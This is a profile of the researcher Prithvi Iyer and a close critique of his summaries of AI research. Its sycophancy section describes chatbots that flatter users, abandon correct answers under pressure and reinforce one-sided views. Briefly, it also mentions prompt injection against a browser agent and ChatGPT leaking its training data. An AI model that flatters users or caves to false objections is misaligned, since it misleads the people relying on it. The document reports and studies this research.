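# Prithvi Iyer: career and writing on AI research and technology policy

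## Who is Prithvi Iyer, and how did he come to write about technology policy?

Prithvi Iyer is a researcher and writer from India who explains academic work on artificial intelligence, social media and democracy to general readers. Since December 8, 2025, he has been communications and research manager at the University of Pennsylvania's Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy (the Penn center), which studies how information spreads and how that affects democratic politics. From 2023 to 2025, he was program manager at Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication on technology and democracy, where he wrote more than 50 summaries of new research.

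Many web pages still list the Tech Policy Press job as his current one. The outlet's own fellowship pages still list him under his old title as the contact for questions, although its contributor biography, *Prithvi Iyer*, has the correct post. The Penn center, also called Penn MEDIATED, announced his arrival in *Welcoming Our New Staff* (2025). Its news page, *A MEDIATED Feed*, has posts up to spring 2026 and still lists him among the core staff.

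### Kashmir and the psychology of terrorism

Iyer earned a bachelor's degree with honors in psychology, with a concentration in international relations, at Ashoka University in India. He was also a teaching fellow there for courses in clinical psychology and statistics. According to *Prithvi Iyer*, a student biography from the Keough School, his later graduate school, Ashoka's psychology department gave his research on political violence in Kashmir its award for the best undergraduate thesis.

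He described what appears to be the same research in *Broadening the notion of 'peace' in conflict ridden Kashmir* (2019), an article for the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in Delhi. (He refers to a "post-graduate" dissertation there, but the subject and the dates fit.) Kashmir is a Himalayan region that India and Pakistan both claim, and Indian forces have fought militants there for decades. A 2015 survey by Médecins Sans Frontières and two Kashmiri institutions had found that more than 415,000 people in the region met the criteria for major depression. Iyer and his co-researcher, Nethra Palepu, instead studied how young people there cope with ordinary stress, such as exams and relationships. In September and October 2018 they gave a questionnaire to 60 undergraduates, 30 from Kashmir and 30 from New Delhi, and interviewed 20 Kashmiri students. They based the questions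 on the COPE inventory, a standard psychological measure of how people respond to stress.

The Kashmiri students most often reported turning to religion, followed by acceptance, which means taking a bad outcome as given without trying to change it. Few distracted themselves. Iyer thought that people who live with curfews and strikes come to see their lives as controlled by outside forces. He also attributed the lack of distraction to closed cinemas, the absence of malls, and an internet that could go off at any moment. The study was a pilot, and his article gives no results for the Delhi students, so it is unclear how far the pattern is specific to Kashmir. In an interview, one student remembered losing at least 150 of 250 school days to strikes. Iyer concluded that an absence of violence is necessary but not sufficient for peace, and that the governments in Srinagar and New Delhi should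 treat mental health as part of peacebuilding.

At ORF he was a research assistant in the Mumbai office, and his main subject became violent extremism. His most ambitious publication there, the January 2020 issue brief *The myth of 'Pure Evil'* (Iyer, 2020), argues against the belief that terrorists are religious fanatics from broken homes who have no morals. He cites the psychiatrist Marc Sageman, who found documented childhood trauma in only one of 171 profiles of jihadists, and evidence that most recruits to the Islamic State did not regularly attend a mosque. In his account, recruits share a need to belong. A recruiter takes a personal grievance, connects it to the suffering of a larger group, and then sharply divides that group from everyone else.

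Iyer also challenges the rational choice model, which holds that terrorists use violence because it is the most effective means to their ends. He grants that the model has some evidence behind it. The political scientist Robert Pape had shown that suicide bombers rarely have mental disorders, and that groups such as the secular Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka used suicide attacks to force territorial concessions. As counterevidence, Iyer cites a study by the anthropologists Jeremy Ginges and Scott Atran, who presented Israelis and Palestinians with hypothetical peace deals that traded disputed land for material benefits. A model of pure self-interest predicts that a better offer wins more support, but many participants regarded the land as sacred, and the offer itself enraged them.

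The neuroscience is the weakest part of the brief. Iyer hopes that brain imaging can show what two kinds of terrorist, the callous psychopath and the well-adjusted recruit, have in common. Yet he reports that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in moral judgment, was unusually inactive in psychopathic prisoners but highly active in Taliban supporters when researchers asked them about dying for jihad. Those results suggest two different profiles, and much of the other evidence comes from ordinary prisoners. He does warn against drawing simple conclusions from brain scans. His argument about torture is also weak. He argues that torture works only if the victim connects the pain with the wrongness of the act, which someone with a different moral code will not do. That may be true of punishment, but a prisoner does not have to feel guilty to give an interrogator a name or an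 address.

In the same period, Iyer wrote two shorter ORF articles, one on recruitment and one on India's strategies against extremism. He also worked on *The ORF Foreign Policy Survey 2021* (Pant, Iyer and colleagues, 2021), which asked 2,037 young Indians about their country's conduct abroad between the first and second waves of the pandemic. According to The Jakarta Post's *Indian youth preferences on foreign policy RCEP is missed* (2021), 72 percent rated India's foreign policy as good or very good, but only 42 percent backed the decision to leave the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asian trade pact. Penn MEDIATED says Iyer helped launch the poll as an annual project and helped organize the Raisina Dialogue, ORF's large yearly conference on geopolitics.

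### The turn to technology

Iyer does not seem to have publicly explained why he moved from the psychology of conflict to technology, so the reasons can only be inferred from what he published and when. The dates show that the change began at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), before he went to the United States. The *Author archive for Prithvi Iyer* at the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), a research network, has three articles from May 2020 to April 2021, all on India. ORF also lists one of them as its own work, which helps to establish that this is the same writer.

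The earliest article is about the internet and "lone wolf" terrorism, a subject close to his work on recruitment. Two months later, *From Fears to Conviction* (Iyer, 2020) criticized internet shutdowns, which Indian authorities had defended as a way to fight terrorism and disinformation. India accounted for 67 percent of the world's documented shutdowns. Iyer had encountered the subject before, since the students in his Kashmir study had lived with an internet that the authorities could switch off.

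By 2021 he was writing about governments and social media platforms. In *Koo*, Iyer (2021) examines an Indian microblogging site that imitated Twitter. The site came out of a government competition for homegrown apps, and its popularity first surged after Indian and Chinese troops clashed in the Galwan Valley in the summer of 2020. Iyer argues that governments want the discussion on social media to match their own interests, and that a government at odds with a foreign platform has reason to favor a friendlier local one.

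He then went to the University of Notre Dame, where he completed a master's degree in global affairs at the Keough School in 2023 and served as assistant director of the Peacetech and Polarization Lab. According to his Keough School biography, his aims as a student were to understand international security through psychology and to reduce identity politics and hate speech against political minorities. These aims did not include technology, but the longest piece he published as a graduate student is about surveillance.

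That piece, *How Big Data Can Bolster Autocratic Legitimacy* (Iyer, 2022), is a September 2022 policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute, a research institute in Tokyo. In it, Iyer asks how a ruler can watch citizens more closely without losing their support. The institute has author pages with the same biography for both "Prithvi Iyer" and "Prithvi Subramani Iyer", and his student page at the Keough School links to the brief.

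Iyer starts with how autocracies fall. Between 1946 and 2000, military coups overthrew 66 of 198 autocratic regimes. From 2000 to 2017, coups removed only 9 percent, and protests by citizens brought down twice as many governments. If the danger now comes mostly from the public, Iyer argues, an autocrat has to keep the public's goodwill. Large-scale data collection threatens that goodwill, so the autocrat presents it as a source of two things people already want, safety and convenience. Iyer returns to psychology to explain why people accept surveillance presented as protection, citing Abraham Maslow's theory of human needs, which ranks safety among the most basic.

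He gives examples of each. Chinese police in Xinjiang use a system that combines camera footage, license plates, and health and banking records with data on whether people are Uighur and how often they pray. The government says the system protects against terrorism. The Indian government promotes the Aadhaar identity card, which holds iris scans and fingerprints, as a way to prevent fraud and give people access to welfare. But people need it for 427 government schemes, and the agency in charge told 127 Muslims in Hyderabad to prove their citizenship. Egypt promised residents of a planned "smart city" near Cairo a single app for paying bills and reporting problems, but the sensors used in such a city would also give the state a great deal of personal data. China's pandemic app assigned each user a color for health status and sent the user's location and identity number to the police.

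Iyer documents the surveillance and the official promises well enough, but he has much less evidence that the promises win people over, which is harder to show. He concedes that opinion polls on predictive policing in China are hard to find, and relies instead on internal Chinese documents and a Pew survey of Americans. For India, he cites a 1992 study that found that people in South Asia reported a lower need for privacy than Westerners. The Xinjiang case is also in tension with his argument, because he quotes a Human Rights Watch researcher who says that most people there do not know the police system exists. If so, secrecy protects the government from a backlash, and it does not need to persuade anyone with promises of safety. He also reports that China's strict pandemic surveillance provoked a large backlash, which he describes as a possible breaking point for this way of ruling.

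Iyer writes that researchers found a website with the identity numbers of more than 500,000 minors, but the headline of the article cited in his footnote refers to 6,983,048 schoolchildren, so his figure is worth checking.

His recommendations follow from the idea that autocrats are protecting their reputations. He wants news media and international bodies to treat indexes of digital repression as a measure of democratic decline. He writes that democracies should sanction governments that use data to repress people, and should stop buying equipment from the Chinese company Huawei to avoid a double standard. He also asks organizations such as the World Economic Forum to leave out unverifiable statistics supplied by a regime, even if that leaves gaps in their tables.

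At ORF in 2020, Iyer asked why recruits find extremist messages attractive. In 2022 he asked why government messages appeal to citizens. Both explanations start from a basic human need, which was belonging in the first case and safety in the second. This similarity is the best evidence for linking the two halves of his career, though the link remains an inference.

### Tech Policy Press

Iyer joined Tech Policy Press in 2023, the year he finished his master's degree. The outlet publishes news, analysis and opinion on technology and democracy. Justin Hendrix, its chief executive and editor, previously ran NYC Media Lab and spent more than a decade at The Economist. Foundations and individual donors fund the outlet.

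Much of Iyer's job as a program manager at Tech Policy Press did not involve writing. According to Penn MEDIATED, he managed the fellowship program and helped run community events and other outreach. Tech Policy Press launched the fellowships in August 2023 to bring in new writers and widen its coverage, with money from Reset, an initiative that works on technology and democracy. According to Tech Policy Press' *Fellowship Program 2024*, reporting fellows wrote original articles on subjects they chose with the editors, while information fellows tracked laws and regulations in different countries. Tech Policy Press planned to have seven part-time fellows that year, and the page has profiles of six.

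Tech Policy Press' *Fellowship Program 2025* reports more than 800 applications for nine fellowships. Hendrix, Lennett and Iyer (2025) gave a figure of close to 700 in the January announcement, *Tech Policy Press Names New Editors and 2025 Reporting Fellows*. Either way, just over 1% of applicants got a place. The nine included a lawyer who specializes in disability and technology, an investigative journalist in São Paulo, and a former director of India's Internet Freedom Foundation. Ramsha Jahangir, a Pakistani journalist and 2024 fellow, became the outlet's associate editor, and two other 2024 fellows, Dean Jackson and Amber Sinha, became part-time contributing editors.

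The rest of his writing, apart from a few opinion pieces, is research summaries. Most are research digests, which summarize one study or report for readers who will not read the original. Iyer has also written research roundups, which cover several studies of one question, each under the same headings, so that readers can compare them.

Some of the studies he summarizes are preprints, papers that researchers release before peer review, in which other specialists check them for a journal or conference. Preprints let a writer cover a fast-moving field such as AI while the results are new, but the writer has to do more of the checking because the methods and numbers may still change before publication.

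Iyer had practice at this kind of writing. His 2020 brief on terrorism mostly summarizes other people's experiments for policymakers. Like any such summary, it risks giving results more weight than the studies support.

### The move to Penn

The Penn center is a young institution directed by Duncan Watts, a computational social scientist, and Christopher Yoo, a professor of law and technology. Alex Engler, a former director for democracy and technology at the US National Security Council, became executive director in May 2025. According to Penn MEDIATED's *Mission Statement*, the center brings together scholars from seven schools and centers at the university, and the Knight Foundation has committed $5 million over five years, with another $5 million from other sources.

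Its directors are skeptical of some common beliefs about technology and politics. *An Introduction from Center Co-Directors Duncan Watts and Christopher Yoo* says that television divides Americans politically more than social media does, and reports that between 2016 and 2019, 17 percent of Americans lived in partisan echo chambers on television, compared with 4 percent of those who got their news mainly online. Watts and Yoo estimate that fake news makes up about 0.15 percent of what Americans consume as news, and they consider the slanted presentation of true facts a bigger problem. The center also funds research on science communication, and one of its first 12 grants went to a study of "narrative license", the researchers' term for scientific claims that go further than the evidence.

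In its December 2025 announcement, the center gave Iyer's title and earlier work but did not list his new duties. Several of its projects resemble his work at Tech Policy Press. Penn MEDIATED has built a searchable compendium of Penn studies on information and democracy, with an overview of each paper, its key findings and why it matters outside the university. In spring 2026 it also had a dashboard with plain-language summaries of 71 papers on how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, handle political subjects. The center does not name Iyer as the author of either project, and an earlier Penn MEDIATED newsletter introduced a student analyst working on the compendium. Iyer probably has some role in both, given his title.

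## How does he summarize a single study?

Iyer's research digest of March 4, 2025 covers the AI Agent Index, a public database of AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human intervention, such as fixing a computer program or booking a trip. Researchers at MIT, Stanford, Harvard and several other universities built the index and described it a month earlier in a preprint, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025). Iyer took about a dozen figures from the paper, so readers can check his digest closely against it.

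The digest, *Researchers Develop an AI Agent Index to Inform Governance of Agentic Systems* (Iyer, 2025), opens with a short explanation of the problem, followed by three sections titled "Methods," "Findings," and "Limitations and Conclusion."

### What each part contains

Iyer opens by explaining why the study matters. Companies are selling more and more agents, he writes, but the public knows little about how developers build them or how they affect society. He then says the index could be useful to people who want to know the risks of an agent they are dealing with, auditors deciding what to test, and policymakers writing rules. He also mentions a similar project, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Tech Policy Press covered in 2023.

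The Methods section starts with a difficulty, which is that experts do not agree on what an AI agent is. Iyer lists four criteria that the researchers used to decide:

- **Underspecification:** the system can reach a goal without detailed step-by-step instructions.
- **Directness of impact:** it can affect the outside world with minimal human involvement, for example by writing and running code.
- **Goal-directedness:** its decisions serve a specific goal.
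- **Long-term planning:** it can reason through a problem with many steps, make a plan and carry it out in order.

The researchers also wanted systems that were either commercial products or open source. They found 67 between August 2024 and January 2025 and wrote an "agent card" for each, with facts about the system, its underlying model and any safety evaluations. They asked developers for corrections and further information, and 36 percent responded.

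One example is the AI Agent Index's card *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, which covers an Anthropic model that can operate a computer by moving the cursor and typing. The card has one field for Anthropic's own safety evaluation and separate fields for outside testing, which was done by the US and British AI safety institutes and the evaluator METR. It lists both the development cost and the safeguards against harmful actions as "Unknown".

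In the Findings section, Iyer lists the results as bullet points, in the same order as the paper. Half of the 67 systems came out in the second half of 2024, and 45 came from the United States. Companies made 73.1 percent of the 67, and universities made the rest. Software engineering and computer operation were the purpose of 74.6 percent. The results on disclosure come last, although they matter most for policy. Iyer reports that developers had released code for 33 systems and documentation for 47, but information about safety policies for only 13 and safety evaluations for only five.

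The last section describes three limitations of the index. It leaves out agents that organizations use privately, it covers only systems in English, and most developers did not reply, so some may have safety information that the researchers never saw. Iyer then gives his own view that the index "appears to be a useful first step", and ends with the researchers' suggestions for policymakers.

### How closely the digest matches the paper

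All the figures in the digest are in the paper. Iyer also quotes eight passages accurately, apart from one harmless slip ("AI agentic systems" for "agentic AI systems"). His paraphrases are less reliable, because he sometimes describes a correct number as something slightly different from what the researchers counted.

The figure of five safety evaluations is the hardest to interpret, partly because the paper is inconsistent. Casper and colleagues counted safety testing by the developer separately from testing by outsiders. They write that five systems (7.5 percent) have public information about the developer's own testing and six (9 percent) have it about external testing, but their chart reverses the two percentages. One version must be wrong, and the rest of the paper doesn't show which.

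So "five" counts only external testing if the chart is right, and only internal testing if the text is right. Iyer probably took it from the text, since he writes about evaluations that developers provided. A reader of the digest will assume that five is the total, but at least six systems had some kind of publicly disclosed safety testing, because one of the two categories has six systems. The total could be as high as 10, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet is in both categories. This does not change the broad conclusion that very few developers disclosed any testing. Another summary of the same paper, the Center for AI Policy's *New Analysis of AI Agents Highlights a Serious Lack of Safety Oversight*, gave the share as "less than 10%", which is correct for either kind of testing.

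The digest is wrong about who makes agents. Iyer writes that "big AI companies" created 73.1 percent of the systems, but Casper and colleagues write only "companies". Their 49 company systems seem to come from about 46 different companies, because only Google DeepMind and OpenAI have more than one entry. The abstract also mentions startups as well as leading developers. Iyer omits the paper's finding that most of the systems with formal, public safety testing came from a few large companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A reader of the digest could therefore conclude that big companies dominate the market and disclose little, when the paper describes a market of many small developers in which a few big companies did most of the disclosing.

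Iyer also attributes all 45 American systems to companies, but at least four came from Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. He later writes that US tech firms developed most of the systems in the index. That may be true, but the paper's totals are not enough to prove it, because the paper does not report how many of the 18 university systems are American.

Some of the other changes affect how a reader would judge the research:

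- Iyer writes that the team contacted developers about entries with limited public data. In fact the researchers contacted the developers of every agent, so the 36 percent response rate describes the whole sample and not only its most secretive members.
- He presents the four criteria as requirements, with words such as "must". Casper and colleagues borrowed them from earlier research and looked for systems with some combination of the four. In practice they asked whether a system could do a diverse range of tasks and had meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o, a comparison Iyer leaves out.
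- He writes that the researchers want to combine such indexes with "existing regulatory frameworks". They actually proposed adding them to registries of AI models, as one of several options policymakers "could consider". In the digest this becomes "crucial".

Iyer adds a few inferences of his own, which are harder to spot because he puts them next to the results. After the figure of 74.6 percent, he writes that agents seem best suited to "structured, logic-driven tasks" and less to open-ended problem-solving. He introduces this with "This suggests" but does not say the idea is his. The paper gives little support for it. Casper and colleagues excluded systems that could not handle a diverse range of tasks in an open-ended way, and they define computer-use agents as ones that interact with computers "open-endedly". They also left out many customer service agents that did not meet their criteria,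 so the index is a poor guide to what agents in general are used for.

He has better support when he treats the launches of late 2024 as a sign of growing interest among companies, because the researchers also found that releases were speeding up. But the index leaves out systems that were obsolete by the end of 2024, so it probably undercounts earlier releases.

Iyer also calls developers "quite transparent" about what their systems can do and how people use them, citing the 33 systems with public code. This description is generous to the companies, because 16 of the 18 university systems released their code, according to the paper, which leaves 17 of the 49 company systems, or about 35 percent.

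The most important point Iyer leaves out is a warning from Casper and colleagues that developers could game an index like theirs by disclosing just enough to look responsible. They chose not to score developers partly for this reason, and policymakers considering disclosure rules would want to know about the risk. Iyer also does not mention that the paper was a preprint.

### The 2025 edition

The digest describes the market at the end of 2024. A new edition of the index came out in February 2026 with a paper, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which covers 30 agents in more depth than the earlier edition, with 45 pieces of information on each. The peer-reviewed version appeared in June 2026 in the proceedings of FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

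The definition of an agent is now stricter. A system must be able to work with little oversight, pursue complex goals, act on its environment through software tools, and adapt to new tasks. Because all four are required, Iyer's "must" would be right for this edition. The agent must also be a general-purpose product that the public can use without programming skills, and either the agent or its developer must be prominent.

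Staufer and colleagues found that disclosure about safety was still poor:

| Safety disclosure at the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents with no published results from internal safety testing | 25 of 30 |
| Agents with no information on third-party testing | 23 of 30 |
| Agents with a system card of their own | 4 of 30 |
| Safety-related fields with no public information | 135 of 240 |

A system card is a developer's report on tests of a system's abilities and risks. The four agents with their own cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Most other developers published nothing or relied on tests of the underlying language model. Leon Staufer, the lead author, argues in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026) that testing the model is not enough, because much of an agent's dangerous behavior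 comes from its tools, memory and planning. A model that is safe in a chat window may do more damage once it can make purchases or open someone's accounts.

Disclosure varied widely. Staufer and colleagues found information in all eight safety categories for Claude Code, but in only one for the agents of Moonshot AI and Manus. Business agents had the most gaps, with 66 percent of their safety fields empty, compared with 60 percent for browser agents and 44 percent for chat agents. The gaps in browser agents are especially worrying because users often have little chance to step in while these agents work. For Perplexity's browser, Comet, the researchers found no agent safety evaluation or third-party testing, although security researchers had shown that malicious text on a web page could make it carry out commands.

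These results are not directly comparable with the ones Iyer reported. The share of agents with published internal testing looks higher in the new edition, but the researchers chose a different and more prominent group of products. They also rewrote most of the questions. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, only nine fields stayed the same. The researchers relied mainly on public information in both editions, so an empty field does not prove that a company did no testing.

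Some of the new edition's figures changed after the first announcement. In February 2026, the University of Cambridge announced that 198 of the index's 1,350 fields had no public information and that five agents had known security incidents or concerns. Staufer and colleagues reported these counts as 227 and eight in a later version of the paper.

### A news item on ChatGPT

*New Study Suggests ChatGPT Vulnerability with Potential Privacy Implications* (Iyer, 2023), published on November 29, 2023, summarizes a single preprint by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities. They found that ChatGPT could reveal parts of its training text, including the names, email addresses and phone numbers of dozens of people. The chatbot also reproduced passages from books and academic articles, and Iyer connects this to the question of whether AI companies should pay authors.

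The piece has no section headings and reads like a news report. It opens with a question to the reader, and Iyer says near the top that the results "have not been peer reviewed". He repeats the caution later with "if the findings hold". The 2025 digest has a section on limitations but no such warning.

The news item also includes outside comments, which the digest does not. Justin Sherman, founder of Global Cyber Strategies, told Tech Policy Press that the study confirmed how outdated it is to treat personal data as fair game for AI training because it is publicly available. Iyer also quotes an X post by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called generative AI "a reckless bull in a china shop". These comments help explain why the result matters, but neither man assesses whether the study is sound. Both are critical of the industry, and Iyer includes no response from OpenAI, which makes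 ChatGPT.

His own opinion is much easier to see here than in the digest. He calls the implications for privacy "grave" and writes that developers must respond. He also writes that existing checks on AI development do not appear to be enough. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one preprint about one company's chatbot, but readers can tell that it is Iyer's view and not a finding of the study.

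## How does he compare several studies of one question?

On October 17, 2025, Iyer published *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025), one of his research roundups. It covers three studies of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when that makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse.

One earlier roundup covered chatbots and mental health, and another, published on September 24, covered chatbots and addiction. According to *Synthesis of three peer-reviewed studies on AI chatbot addiction and dopamine mechanisms* (2026), a set of outside notes on the addiction roundup, one of the roundup's three studies identified four routes to addiction. One is the unpredictability of a chatbot's answers, which the researchers compared to a slot machine. Another is agreeable replies that make users feel understood. Iyer uses these agreeable replies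 as his link to the third roundup, since a chatbot that affirms people's beliefs can make them more dependent on it.

For each study, he gives the date, authors and place of publication, followed by an overview, a section on why the study matters, the results, and a takeaway. Readers can see from the publication line that all three studies were preprints, but unlike his digest of the AI Agent Index, the roundup has no section on limitations.

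Iyer opens with two questions: how researchers measure sycophancy, and what it does to users and their political beliefs.

### How often chatbots give in

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) tested versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on mathematics problems and medical questions. They objected to each answer and recorded whether the chatbot changed it. The weakest of the four types of objection just said the answer was wrong, and the stronger ones added a claim of expertise, then an invented justification, then a fake citation.

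Iyer reports that 58.19 percent of the interactions showed sycophancy. He explains that the researchers distinguished regressive sycophancy, in which the chatbot gives up a correct answer for a wrong one, from progressive sycophancy, in which it does the reverse. He does not say how the 58.19 percent divides between the two types.

Fanous and colleagues found progressive sycophancy in 43.52 percent of interactions and regressive sycophancy in 14.66 percent, so the chatbot ended up with the right answer in about three quarters of the cases counted as sycophantic. Chatbots abandoned a correct answer under pressure in about one interaction in seven, but a reader who sees only the total could think they did so more than half the time.

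Progressive sycophancy may still be a weakness, because a chatbot that gives in to any objection is only as reliable as its user. But it is odd to count a corrected mistake as a failure. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a later paper that uses the same test, counts only the regressive type, because the progressive type is "not clearly an error".

The split also changes the ranking of the chatbots. Iyer writes in the roundup that Gemini had the highest rate of sycophancy, at 62.47 percent, and ChatGPT the lowest, at 56.71 percent. But Gemini had the lowest rate of regressive sycophancy, or switching to a wrong answer, at 9.25 percent, and Claude had the highest, at 18.31 percent. Part of the difference may come from how often each chatbot's first answer was wrong, since only a wrong first answer can lead to progressive sycophancy.

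Iyer makes better use of the two types when he discusses how objections are worded. He reports that plain objections produced the most progressive sycophancy and fake citations the most regressive, and he warns that a reference that looks real can lead a chatbot into error. However, he mistakenly calls OpenAI's model GPT-4, when the researchers tested GPT-4o, a later model.

He also reports that chatbots gave in more often, 61.75 percent of the time, when users objected before the chatbot had answered. He leaves out the rate for objections made after the answer, which was 56.52 percent, only about five points lower. Both figures come from the mathematics problems alone, and the medical questions showed no significant difference. Iyer nevertheless presents the result as a sign that chatbots put surface agreement ahead of reasoning.

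*Are You Sure You're Sure?*, a later audit by Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), raises further doubt about that result. The two weakest objections had proposed a specific answer when they came early but not when they came late. Gupta and colleagues wrote a late version that also proposed an answer, and this change alone made models 14 to 50 percentage points more likely to adopt the user's answer. With that difference removed, early objections worked less well than late ones in three of five tests. The audit used small open models, so it could not show how much of the original gap the wording explains. Iyer could not have known about the audit, which came out 11 months later, but he could have reported how small the original gap was.

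Fanous and colleagues also published SycEval in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society.

The second study measured how often chatbots approve of what people do. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models thousands of requests for personal advice and descriptions of questionable behavior. Iyer quotes their main result, that models affirm users' actions "50% more than humans do".

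That appears to be a difference in percentage points, though most readers will take it to mean one and a half times as often. On general advice questions, humans endorsed the user's actions 39 percent of the time, and the preprint's chart labels each model with its difference from that rate. The average difference was 47, which would put the models at about 86 percent, more than twice the human rate. These rates cover only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which made up less than a third of a typical model's replies to the advice questions.

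Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of them. Iyer leaves out this result, which is probably the easiest for a general reader to understand.

### What sycophancy does to users

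Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict that others had judged to be their fault, and read an AI reply that either supported or criticized them. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat.

Iyer reports the direction of the results correctly. People who received support felt more in the right and were less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated the supportive AI as better and more trustworthy. He does not give the size of the effects, which were much smaller in the live chats, the more realistic experiment, than in the imagined conflicts. Support raised people's ratings of their own rightness by 25 percent in the live chats and 62 percent in the imagined conflicts, and it reduced their willingness to make amends by 10 percent and 28 percent, respectively.

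Iyer also says little in the roundup about the comparison group. In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues told the "non-sycophantic" chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The experiment therefore compares support with disapproval, and the criticism may account for some of the difference. Iyer calls this chatbot only "non-sycophantic", which readers could easily take to mean neutral.

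He is also more certain than the researchers about the cause. He writes that they attribute the results to supportive replies that were less likely to mention the other person, but Cheng and colleagues describe this as one possible explanation, based on an exploratory analysis.

The researchers submitted their paper to *Science* on October 16, 2025, the day before the roundup came out. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the peer-reviewed version there in March under the same title. The new version changed the 50 percent figure to 49 percent and added a third experiment with 801 people, which brought the total to 2,405 participants. Everyone in the third experiment read replies written by AI, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. People trusted the replies less when they believed an AI had written them, but the replies influenced them just as much.

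The main results of the first two experiments stayed the same, so the findings Iyer reported held up in peer review. The new version also has some evidence of what people did, beyond what they said they would do. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of participants whose AI had criticized them apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those whose AI had supported them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison and explain that people often took neutral replies as support.

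The evidence for "dependence", a word in the paper's title, is weaker. People in the two original experiments said they were 13 percent more likely to use the supportive AI again for similar questions, but this was an intention stated after one session. Some of the same researchers have since followed people for longer. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five studies with 3,075 people, including one study that lasted three weeks. They conclude that sycophantic AI changes how people approach their closest relationships.

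In the third study in the roundup, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people on the topics of gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. In the first experiment, participants discussed gun control with either ordinary GPT-4o, a version instructed to validate their views, or a version instructed to challenge them. A control group talked about cats and dogs, as Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. Iyer quotes a result "compared to the control condition" but never says what that condition was.

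According to Iyer, the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised people's certainty by 4.04 points, while the challenging one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. These are small changes after a short conversation, and he does not say in the roundup whether they lasted.

His account of the third experiment is clearer. Rathje and colleagues tested whether people's views became more extreme because the chatbot made them feel validated or because it gave them only the facts that suited them. They made two versions of each chatbot, one that supplied facts and one that did not. The agreeable and disagreeable chatbots had different effects on extremity only when they supplied facts. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. If this is right, a company that made its chatbot less flattering without changing which facts it gave would do little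 to reduce extremity.

Iyer also omits the finding that participants considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. This helps explain the risk, because people may not notice when a chatbot is telling them only what they want to hear.

### Different meanings of sycophancy

The three studies share a word, but they measured different things:

| Study | What the chatbot does | What the researchers compared |
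|---|---|---|
| Fanous and colleagues | Changes its answer after an objection | Answers before and after the objection, or with an objection made in advance |
| Cheng and colleagues | Approves of the user's actions | AI advice with human advice, then supportive with critical AI |
| Rathje and colleagues | Supports the user's political opinion | Agreeable, disagreeable and ordinary chatbots, and a chat about pets |

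Cheng and colleagues use their own term, "social sycophancy", for affirming a user's actions, perspectives and self-image. They believed theirs was the first empirical study of how common this is and how it affects people. Iyer never uses the term and applies their claim to AI sycophancy in general. That broader claim is hard to reconcile with his own roundup, because the study of political attitudes he includes is a month older than theirs and also tests effects on users.

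The problem is common in the field. For *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Although 94.3 percent of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, the group disagreed about which behaviors count. They rated 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Giving up a correct answer under pressure, known as regressive sycophancy, had the highest average rating. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while deferential language averaged only 0.21. Cheng, Rathje and Meryl Ye all worked on the survey, so two of the three teams in Iyer's roundup had members involved in it.

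Even specialists can confuse the terms. Ye and colleagues describe progressive sycophancy as agreeing with an incorrect objection, which is the opposite of what it means in SycEval. They also point out that Gemini was the most sycophantic model in SycEval but the least in ELEPHANT, which tests how chatbots validate people who ask for advice. A ranking like the one in the roundup therefore applies only to the behavior the test measured.

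Iyer also does not address an apparent conflict between two of the studies he discusses. Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots readily approve of users' actions without being told to, and GPT-4o was among the models they tested. But Rathje and colleagues found that default GPT-4o had no significant effect on how extreme people's political views were. Iyer concludes that the default model "did not behave like a sycophantic chatbot" in that experiment, but a lack of change in people's opinions is only indirect evidence of what the chatbot said. GPT-4o may be quick to agree about a family quarrel but more balanced about gun control. It may also have flattered people in the experiment without giving them one-sided facts.

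The shared headings make it easy to look up when each study appeared, who did it, and what the researchers concluded. They are less useful for deciding which study to trust, because no heading covers the sample, the comparison group or the limitations. Iyer gives the number of participants for only one of the two studies of users. Each study has its own takeaway, but the article ends after the third without combining them to answer the two questions it opens with.

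Iyer reports two related findings without connecting them. Rathje and colleagues traced more extreme views to one-sided facts, and Cheng and colleagues found that supportive replies were less likely to consider the other person's perspective. In both cases, the harm may come less from the praise than from what the chatbot leaves out.

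## What positions does he take in his own name?

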